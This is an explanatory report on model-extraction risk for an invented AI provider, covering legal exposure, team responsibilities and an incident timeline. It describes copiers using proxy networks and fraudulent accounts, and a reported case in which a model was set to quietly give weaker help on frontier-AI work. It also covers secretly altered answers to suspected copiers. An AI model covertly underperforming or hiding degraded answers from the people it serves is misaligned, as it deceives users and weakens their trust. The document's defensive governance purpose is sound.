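A company listed on an American stock exchange has to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, on or through the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. An incident can meet this definition even if nobody steals model weights or suffers an injury. A campaign that used stolen credentials to expose hidden reasoning would probably count as an incident. It is less clear whether a campaign that bought ordinary answers in breach of the company's terms would count, because the company intended to sell those answers, and no court has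 decided the question.

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The invented company estimated that a copy of its model could take $730,000 of its $7.3 million in annual sales. If the company were listed, a 10% fall in revenue would be hard to dismiss as immaterial. It would also have to decide without unreasonable delay whether the loss was material, and it could not postpone the deadline by leaving the loss unmeasured.

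Extraction can matter to investors even if it isn't a cybersecurity incident. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet over a report that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already happened. A company that tells lawmakers that rivals have copied its best capabilities should not tell investors only that this might happen. Private companies do not have to file these reports, but they must not mislead people who buy their shares. If the invented company knew of a serious extraction campaign while raising money, it should tell the new investors.

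### Harm done by a surrogate

Suppose someone copies a provider's model, removes its safeguards and releases it, and a criminal uses the copy to defraud thousands of people. If the victims can't find whoever copied the model, they may sue the original provider instead. No court has ruled on such a claim.

The victims would probably argue negligence. They would have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused their loss. Their best evidence might be the industry's own statements. After Anthropic warned in February 2026 that copies were unlikely to keep the original's protections, other providers will find it hard to call the danger unforeseeable. The victims could also argue that only the provider could have noticed the copying.

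The provider would answer that American courts do not usually hold people responsible for failing to stop a stranger from harming someone else. The copier chose to train and release the model, and the criminal chose to use it. In similar cases, where a driver left the keys in a car and a thief ran someone over, most courts have not held the driver liable, but some have where the theft and the dangerous driving were both foreseeable.

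Causation would be at least as hard to prove. A watermark test might show that the surrogate learned from the provider's answers, but not that the ability used in the fraud came from them. The copier could have started with a model that already had that ability, or used another teacher model to add it.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act included a test for harm caused by another person. It required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The final Act omits this test. It doesn't give victims a right to sue and lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible, but it doesn't limit victims' rights under other laws. The old test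 is still a useful checklist for a provider's own risk assessment.

American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

The invented company guessed that there was a one in five chance of someone copying its model in a given year. Suppose a copy has a one in 50 chance of seriously harming someone, with damages of $5 million. P × L is then 0.2 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20,000 a year. On these figures, the company would not be negligent if it declined to spend $88,000 a year checking every customer's identity, but it might be if it ignored a $5,000 measure that would have prevented most copying. A provider that decides against a security measure should record its reasons, since a claimant's lawyers will ask for them.

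European product-liability law gives victims little more recourse against the original provider. A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but the copier is the surrogate's manufacturer. Victims would have difficulty arguing that the teacher's answers are a defective component, because information is not a product according to the directive's preamble. A provider that permitted the distillation is more exposed to liability, because it knew who was making the model and could have insisted on safeguards.

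### What the invented company has to do

The table assumes that the company is privately owned, has customers in the EU and trained its model from scratch.

| Event | Law | Does it apply? | Deadline | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer copies the model through ordinary answers | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | No; the model is too small and nobody was hurt | None | Calculation of training compute |
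| The same campaign | AI Act, Article 55 | No, unless the Commission designates the model | None | The same calculation and capability tests |
| The company sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants | AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, once the high-risk rules start | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Intended uses and results of extraction tests |
| The model generates text for EU customers | AI Act, Article 50 | Probably | Already in force | Release dates and tests of the mark |
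| A copier's prompts reveal personal data | GDPR | Yes, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, or without undue delay to the customer if it controls the data | Time of discovery, affected records and risk assessment |
| Analysts share a card identifier with another provider | GDPR | Yes, if someone could link it to a person | Legal ground needed before sharing | Reasons for sharing and list of recipients |
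| The company secretly alters a customer's answers | FTC Act, Section 5 | Yes; whether it is lawful is untested | No reporting deadline | Evidence for the suspicion, approval, original answers and terms |
| A copy takes a tenth of sales | SEC incident rule | No, while the company is private | Four business days after a finding of materiality, if listed | Loss estimate and reasons for the decision |
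| The company sells shares after discovering the copying | Securities fraud law | Yes | Before investors commit their money | What it told investors and when |
| A surrogate injures someone | Negligence law | Unsettled | Preserve records as soon as a claim seems likely | Exposure estimate and reasons for rejecting any defences |

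## How responsibility falls between security, legal and product teams

A company can miss a legal deadline it knows about because the people who notice extraction are rarely the people who have to act on it. At the invented company, a security analyst sees the alarm, an account manager decides whether to question the customer, and the whole company loses sales a year later if a copy appears. Everyone has done their assigned job, but no one is accountable for letting the campaign run.

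A gap in responsibility arises whenever one team holds the information, another makes the decision and a third deals with the consequences. To close it, the company has to make one person accountable for each decision. That person answers for the result, even if others do the work, and consults colleagues who can object but usually can't veto the decision.

### Who owns AI risk in companies

Surveys suggest that many companies have not settled who is responsible even for AI in general. In 2026 ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and privacy, asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. Of those surveyed, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer (CISO), while 20% did not know. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports a sample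 of more than 3,400 people worldwide.

Compare the Cloud reports that, among the 681 Europeans in the poll, 20% again could not identify who would be accountable. Only 42% were confident that they could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to their leaders or to regulators, and 11% were completely confident.

Some of those who did not know may work for companies where someone is responsible for model extraction. Even so, an analyst who doesn't know whom to call can't pass on an alarm.

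When Acuvity, which sells AI security products, asked in a survey who leads AI security, 29% of respondents named the chief information officer, 17% the chief data officer, 15% infrastructure teams and 14.5% the chief information security officer (CISO), according to Security Magazine. ISACA asked a different question, but in both surveys AI risk usually belonged to someone other than the head of security, whose team is the most likely to see signs of extraction. Deloitte found a CISO in only 49% of the organisations it surveyed in 2026, up from 31% in 2023.

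None of these surveys asked about extraction, and most of the respondents probably work for companies that use AI rather than sell access to a model. The surveys suggest how companies tend to assign AI risk, but model providers may do better or worse.

### When the suspected copier is a good customer

The average customer of the invented company pays $150 a month. The copier in the exposure estimate pays $11,000 for its queries, so if it makes them all from one account in a month, it looks like 73 new customers' worth of business. The company keeps about $6,600 of that after running costs but stands to lose $438,000 in margin if a copy appears. An account manager with a quarterly sales target is responsible for the revenue and has no reason to think about the possible loss.

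许 reports that Anthropic said it gave up meaningful revenue by turning copiers away. This shows that the conflict between security and sales is real and that a company can put security ahead of short-term sales. Anthropic did not give a dollar figure or explain who made the decision. The conflict also extends beyond extraction. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against giving people easy access to their products.

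The company can look for this gap by comparing how long alarms stay open on its hundred largest accounts and on the rest. If alarms on the largest accounts take three times as long to close, someone is probably protecting revenue. Large accounts can also be more complicated to investigate, so the company should read a few case notes before drawing that conclusion.

Sales should not decide whether to close a customer's account. Account managers should supply facts about the customer, and they should receive the same bonus whether or not the company closes the account, so that they have no financial reason to resist.

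### Logs deleted before the lawyers ask for them

Engineers and privacy staff usually set the retention period for logs. They have good reason to keep it short, because stored prompts cost money and can leak. The lawyers who will need the logs may not hear of an extraction campaign until security has finished investigating it.

Suppose a campaign runs for 30 days and the example company deletes each request after 30 days. If security tells the lawyers on day 45, the company has already deleted the requests from the first 15 days. At 16,700 a day, that is about 250,000 requests, or half the evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit in the United States must preserve relevant records, but its lawyers cannot order this until they know about the campaign.

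An auditor can check whether the legal and security teams are talking to each other by asking when legal last stopped data from being deleted because of something security had found. If that has never happened, they probably are not.

The company can automatically suspend deletion for accounts flagged by an unexplained alarm, rather than keep everyone's requests for longer. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless a lawyer renewed it. A request and its answer take about 6 kilobytes as text, so the copier's 500,000 requests and their answers would fill about 3 gigabytes. The suspension should not apply to customers whose contracts forbid storage, unless those contracts make an exception for flagged traffic.

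### A watermark that works only as a label

European law requires many providers to mark generated text, so the legal team often requests the watermark. Engineering then chooses one that satisfies the lawyers and does not slow the model down. Security may not think about tracing copies until a rival model looks suspicious, and by then the company has sold months of answers with a watermark unsuited to tracing.

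Anthropic adopted Claude's watermark as a label and does not claim that the watermark can trace copies. A provider can reasonably make that choice, but it leaves a gap if the company's security plan relies on the watermark as evidence of copying.

The paperwork usually shows signs of this. The specification mentions labelling but not tracing, and nobody has arranged to keep retired keys or tried to detect the mark in a student model.

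Security should therefore run that last test before the company commits to a watermark. The team could train a 3-billion-weight student on 3,000 marked answers, worth $30 at the invented company's price. Three passes through the 3 million tokens would take 6 × 3 billion × 9 million calculations, or about seven minutes on one of the chips in the exposure estimate. A watermark that fails under such easy conditions is almost certainly useless for tracing, though passing doesn't guarantee that it would work against a commercial rival.

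### Altered responses without a review

An engineer may be able to turn on altered responses with a single setting. This benefits the security team, but the support team then receives complaints about bad answers that it can't explain. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends altered responses, so it could make this more common. A security manager could cite the advisory to justify turning them on immediately, without first getting a legal opinion.

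Secret changes to a model can provoke protest, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic had disclosed, in a 319-page document published with Claude Fable 5, that the model would quietly give weaker help with building frontier AI models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers began protesting within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the restrictions "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert called the loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restrictions visible.

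Anthropic had estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 600 requests a day at the hypothetical company. The protest occurred despite this small share because no customer could tell whether their own answers were affected.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping the restrictions secret apply equally well to extraction, although the restrictions were not aimed at it. Its measures against distillation were visible to users, according to a passage from the document that Willison (2026) quotes. In the explanation that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them. It could target invisible ones more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic also warned that making the restrictions visible might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers.

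Neither Goldman nor Willison says who had reviewed the measure, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic skipped a review. It does show that a review has to weigh a safeguard's technical benefits against its effect on customers' trust. Even if security and engineering staff are right that a hidden safeguard is quicker and more precise, the company could lose more in trust than it gains.

At the invented company, the setting should not work until the product team and a lawyer have both approved it for a particular account. The company can check for past misuse by comparing the setting's change history with the record of approvals.

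### Resellers who hold the account data

The staff who sign reseller contracts want to reach more customers, and contracts with few requirements are easier to sign. The security team later discovers that the contract gives it no right to learn who sent a request. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe people who copy models using software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one, so banning accounts on the provider's own API may only move the traffic to a reseller.

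Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single team or company could have seen the whole network.

Suppose a reseller sends the invented company 200,000 requests a day from 400 customers, all through one account. If one of those customers is copying the model with 16,700 requests a day, the copying makes up 8% of the account's traffic and is much harder to detect than it would be in an account that does nothing else. If security does detect it, the company can either tolerate the copying or cut off the reseller, which would cost $2,000 a day in revenue and punish 399 innocent customers. It will probably tolerate the copying, and the usual sign of this is a case file that ends with "reseller traffic, customer unknown".

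The contract should require the reseller to attach a permanent code to each customer's requests, so that the provider can examine each customer separately and block one without blocking the rest. The code need not reveal the customer's name, but the reseller should have to identify a flagged customer within 24 hours. An honest reseller can accept these terms, although a small provider may lack the bargaining power to get them from a large cloud platform.

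许 reports that Anthropic has called on other developers, platforms and companies that run models to build defences too, because copiers can otherwise move to a less protected model. That reason is true, but the call also suits Anthropic, which pays for its own defences while competitors without any keep the copiers' business.

### Nobody to declare an incident

During a suspected extraction campaign, the security team may wait for certainty before raising the alarm, while the legal team waits for facts and the product team worries about publicity. None of the three can decide how to respond, though each can delay the decision.

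ISACA's poll suggests that this is common. IDM reports that 56% of respondents did not know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system in a security incident, and 39% did not know whether it had a documented process for shutting one down. Only 12% said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly. Stopping a system is different from declaring an extraction incident, but both depend on someone having the authority to act before all the facts are known.

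Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) found that companies can easily name an owner for AI decisions, but that the owner's role is narrow and few know what happens when a risk becomes an incident. Schellman is paid to audit companies' AI governance, so it benefits from finding problems, but its result is consistent with ISACA's.

A company can test itself by asking security, legal and product staff separately when its last incident began. If they give three different dates, nobody declared it. To fix this, the company can authorise one person to declare an incident on incomplete information and cancel the declaration later. A declaration should start a written record and a clock. It should not count as an admission that the event meets any law's definition of an incident, which the lawyers can settle afterwards.

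### What the frameworks require

None of the main frameworks for managing AI risk would close these gaps by itself. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Govern function covers culture, policies and responsibilities, and makes senior leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk. Govern 1.5 calls for clearly defined roles and a set frequency for reviewing how the organisation manages risk, according to NIST's comparison with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The framework also lists model theft through a system's endpoints as a common security concern, but it does not specify which executive should make which decisions, or how quickly.

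An organisation can hire an auditor to certify that it follows ISO/IEC 42001. The standard, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities. Designated managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. For each AI objective, the organisation must decide who is responsible and when the work will be finished.

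Several of the standard's controls bear on the six gaps:

- **Logs.** The organisation must record events at least while the system is in use, but the control sets no retention period.
- **Incidents.** It must plan how to tell users about incidents. The control does not mention other providers, and nothing in it determines who declares an incident.
- **Resellers.** It must divide responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties, in whatever way it chooses.

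An organisation can leave out any of these controls if it documents a justification. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 also lists areas that may need defined roles, including security, privacy, human oversight and supplier relationships, but the list does not include model copying. CEN, the European standards body, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, but that adoption alone does not make a certified company compliant with the EU's AI Act.

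MITRE's *Extract AI Model* reproduces the entry on extraction through an API, AML.T0024.002, from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An unofficial copy at PromptRiskDB gives the entry a maturity rating of "realized", the catalogue's term for techniques that attackers have used in practice, and lists logging among the mitigations. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences linked no countermeasures to the entry.

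MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes exfiltration mostly as data leaving the victim's network through hidden channels, while extracted answers leave through the product. A security team that looks only for unusual file transfers would therefore miss extraction. The entry is still useful as a common label, because someone can later put the whole case together if security, legal and product staff all file their notes under AML.T0024.002.

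A company could follow all three frameworks and still have all six gaps. To find them, an assessor should ask for the name of the person responsible for each decision, their deputy and the deadline, because a company can have job titles and policies without anyone knowing that a decision is theirs.

### Seven decisions and their owners

The table shows who is responsible for the main decisions at the invented company. It assumes the company has an in-house lawyer and separate heads of security, product, engineering, support and operations. The probabilities come from the earlier comparison of responses, and the company would set the other triggers based on its own experience.

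| Decision | Accountable | Consults | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Head of security | Product, support | New model release, or more than 20 false alarms a day | 5 working days |
| Log retention | In-house lawyer | Security, data protection officer | Alarm with no innocent explanation | 2 hours to stop deletion |
| Watermark key | Head of engineering | Security, lawyer | New key, suspected leak or request to test a rival's model | 24 hours to replace a leaked key |
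| Altered responses | Head of product | Lawyer and a reviewer from outside the investigation, who must both agree | 98% probability that the account belongs to a copier | 2 working days to decide; automatic end after 7 days |
| Account bans and appeals | Head of support | Security, account manager | 67% probability, or an appeal | 24 hours for a ban; 2 working days for an appeal |
| Sharing indicators | Head of security | Lawyer | High confidence that one operator controls several accounts | 72 hours; same day for corrections |
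| Incident declaration | Head of operations | Nobody beforehand | Stolen credentials, exposed personal data, or ten or more linked accounts | 2 hours |

The head of security should choose the alarm threshold because the security team has to investigate false alarms and is responsible for missed campaigns. Twenty false alarms a day take ten hours of analysts' time. The head of support is a better choice than anyone in sales to decide bans, because support staff have no revenue target and have to deal with customers suspended by mistake. The head of support must give each appeal to someone who did not decide the ban.

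The decision to alter responses is the only one that the people consulted can veto, because a mistake can harm customers who have no way to notice it. Product staff also need a say in visible defences. Anthropic warned developers that its protection for Claude's reasoning might require changes to their software, and a security team working alone could easily overlook that kind of effect on developers.

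The head of operations can declare an incident without consulting anyone, because a late declaration could make the company miss a legal deadline, while an unnecessary one wastes a few hours. The data protection officer advises on retention but does not decide it, because European law bars that officer from roles that conflict with independent supervision.

The working copy of the table should list names and telephone numbers, not just job titles, and include a deputy for every row so that someone can be reached at weekends.

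### From the first alarm to day fifteen

Suppose an alarm at 15:00 on a Friday flags twelve accounts that have been sending variations of one template. An analyst reads fifty of the requests and finds no registered evaluation or permission to distil. Three of the answers contain patients' names, which must have come from documents that a customer supplied for training. At 15:30 the analyst calls the head of operations, who declares an incident and records the time.

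By 17:00, two hours after the alarm, the lawyer has stopped the deletion of data from the twelve accounts and security has temporarily rate-limited them. If nobody had been authorised to declare an incident, the analyst would probably have emailed several managers and gone home. If the first manager read the email at 9:00 on Monday, more than 65 of the 72 hours for reporting a data breach could already have passed. If the accounts were a month old, the company would also have deleted a day of their earliest requests every night of the weekend.

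The head of support has until Saturday afternoon to decide on bans. The head of support suspends nine of the accounts because they share a payment card but use different company names, a pattern that raised the probability of copying to 87% in the earlier example. The other three codes belong to customers of a reseller, which now has 24 hours to identify them. One of the nine suspended accounts is an account manager's best sale of the quarter, and the manager asks for a delay until after a call on Monday. Without a named owner for the decision, the manager would probably get the delay, because nobody on duty at the weekend could refuse it. If the campaign continued at 16,700 answers a day, the company would earn $334 over two days and give the copier another 33,400 answers.

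An engineer also proposes sending altered responses to the reseller's three customers while the company waits. The head of product refuses, because a shared template is much weaker evidence than the table requires. If nobody had owned the decision, the engineer could have changed the setting, and three customers who might be innocent would have received bad answers.

The deadline for reporting the exposed names is 15:30 on Monday. The lawyer has worked out whether the company must notify the authority itself or tell the customer who owns the documents, and uses the preserved logs to estimate how many people are affected. The report can go out before the count is final. Where responsibility is unclear, security often assumes that the lawyer has filed the report while the lawyer waits for security to finish counting. On the same day, the lawyer checks that the message to other companies contains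 no prompts, and the head of security then sends the card identifier to the company's cloud host and another provider.

Fifteen days after the alarm, most of the remaining work is correcting mistakes. One of the nine suspended customers has won its appeal by showing that thieves had taken over its account and added the shared card. The company has restored the account with new credentials, and the head of security has told everyone who received the indicator that this customer was a victim. If no one were responsible for sending that correction, it might never go out, and other providers could keep treating the customer as a copier.

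California's limit for reporting critical safety incidents is also fifteen days. The law does not apply to the invented company, and the lawyer records why. The lawyer then decides whether to keep the preserved logs, and the head of security removes the campaign's requests from the benign reference.

The company should rehearse this with the deputies in charge, preferably without warning on a Friday afternoon, because a rehearsal with the usual managers in a meeting room mostly tests whether they have read the table.

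### One executive or shared ownership

Board members put more weight on clear ownership of AI than executives do. In a survey by the consulting firm Pearl Meyer, 45% of board members and 22% of senior executives named clear executive ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in being ready to use AI (Fortune, 2026). Executives more often chose data quality, infrastructure and security, at 49% compared with 18% of board members. Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey report, said executives worry less about who owns AI because many people in a company are involved with it.

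The executives are right about how the work is spread. Extraction involves detection, contracts, customers and the model itself, and few people understand all four. Shared review also catches mistakes. If each of three independent reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a serious error, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

But shared approval is slow. If four teams must all agree, and each has an 80% chance of answering within two hours, the chance of a decision in that time is

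0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

Committees therefore suit decisions that can wait but could do lasting harm. Half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee, according to IANS Research's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026). Such a committee could review the alarm threshold each quarter or examine a proposal to alter responses. Someone should be able to stop logs from being deleted without waiting for the committee to meet.

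Giving one executive every decision has weaknesses too. A head of security might ban too many customers and a head of product too few, and there may be nobody to check their decisions. Schellman raises the related problem of a person who approves an AI purchase and is then liable when it goes wrong, which gives that person a reason to play down early signs of trouble.

It is better for one executive to answer to the board for the overall result, with the individual decisions divided as in the table. The executive's main task is to settle disputes between owners and to notice when a decision has no owner. At the invented company, this executive could be the head of operations, who has no sales target and did not build the detector. The chief executive could also do it, but only if available within two hours, which is unlikely every week.

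### What a firm of twenty people can do

A firm of twenty people will not have six senior staff to fill the roles in the table, but three can cover them. The technical lead can own the alarm threshold, the watermark key and the sharing of indicators. An operations manager can own log retention, bans and incident declarations. The chief executive can hear appeals and decide on altered responses. Each can deputise for another, as long as nobody hears an appeal against a ban they decided.

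ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size, including sole traders, and NIST's guidance allows for policies that vary with available resources. A small firm can therefore adopt the controls it needs without paying for certification.

An organisation can also remove some of the decisions. If it rules out altering responses, it gives up a defence that performed poorly in tests, and it no longer needs a reviewer and a legal opinion at short notice. If it does not need to trace copies, it can use a simple label to meet the marking rules and record that it will not rely on the label as evidence. It can avoid the reseller problem for a while by selling only to customers who open their own accounts.

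The firm will still need a lawyer it can reach at weekends. If it pays an outside lawyer $500 an hour for ten hours a year and holds two rehearsals a year, each taking three staff two hours at $60 an hour, the total annual cost is $5,720. The invented company's lower estimate of its expected annual loss from extraction was $88,000, so the arrangement would pay for itself if it prevented about one-fifteenth of that loss.
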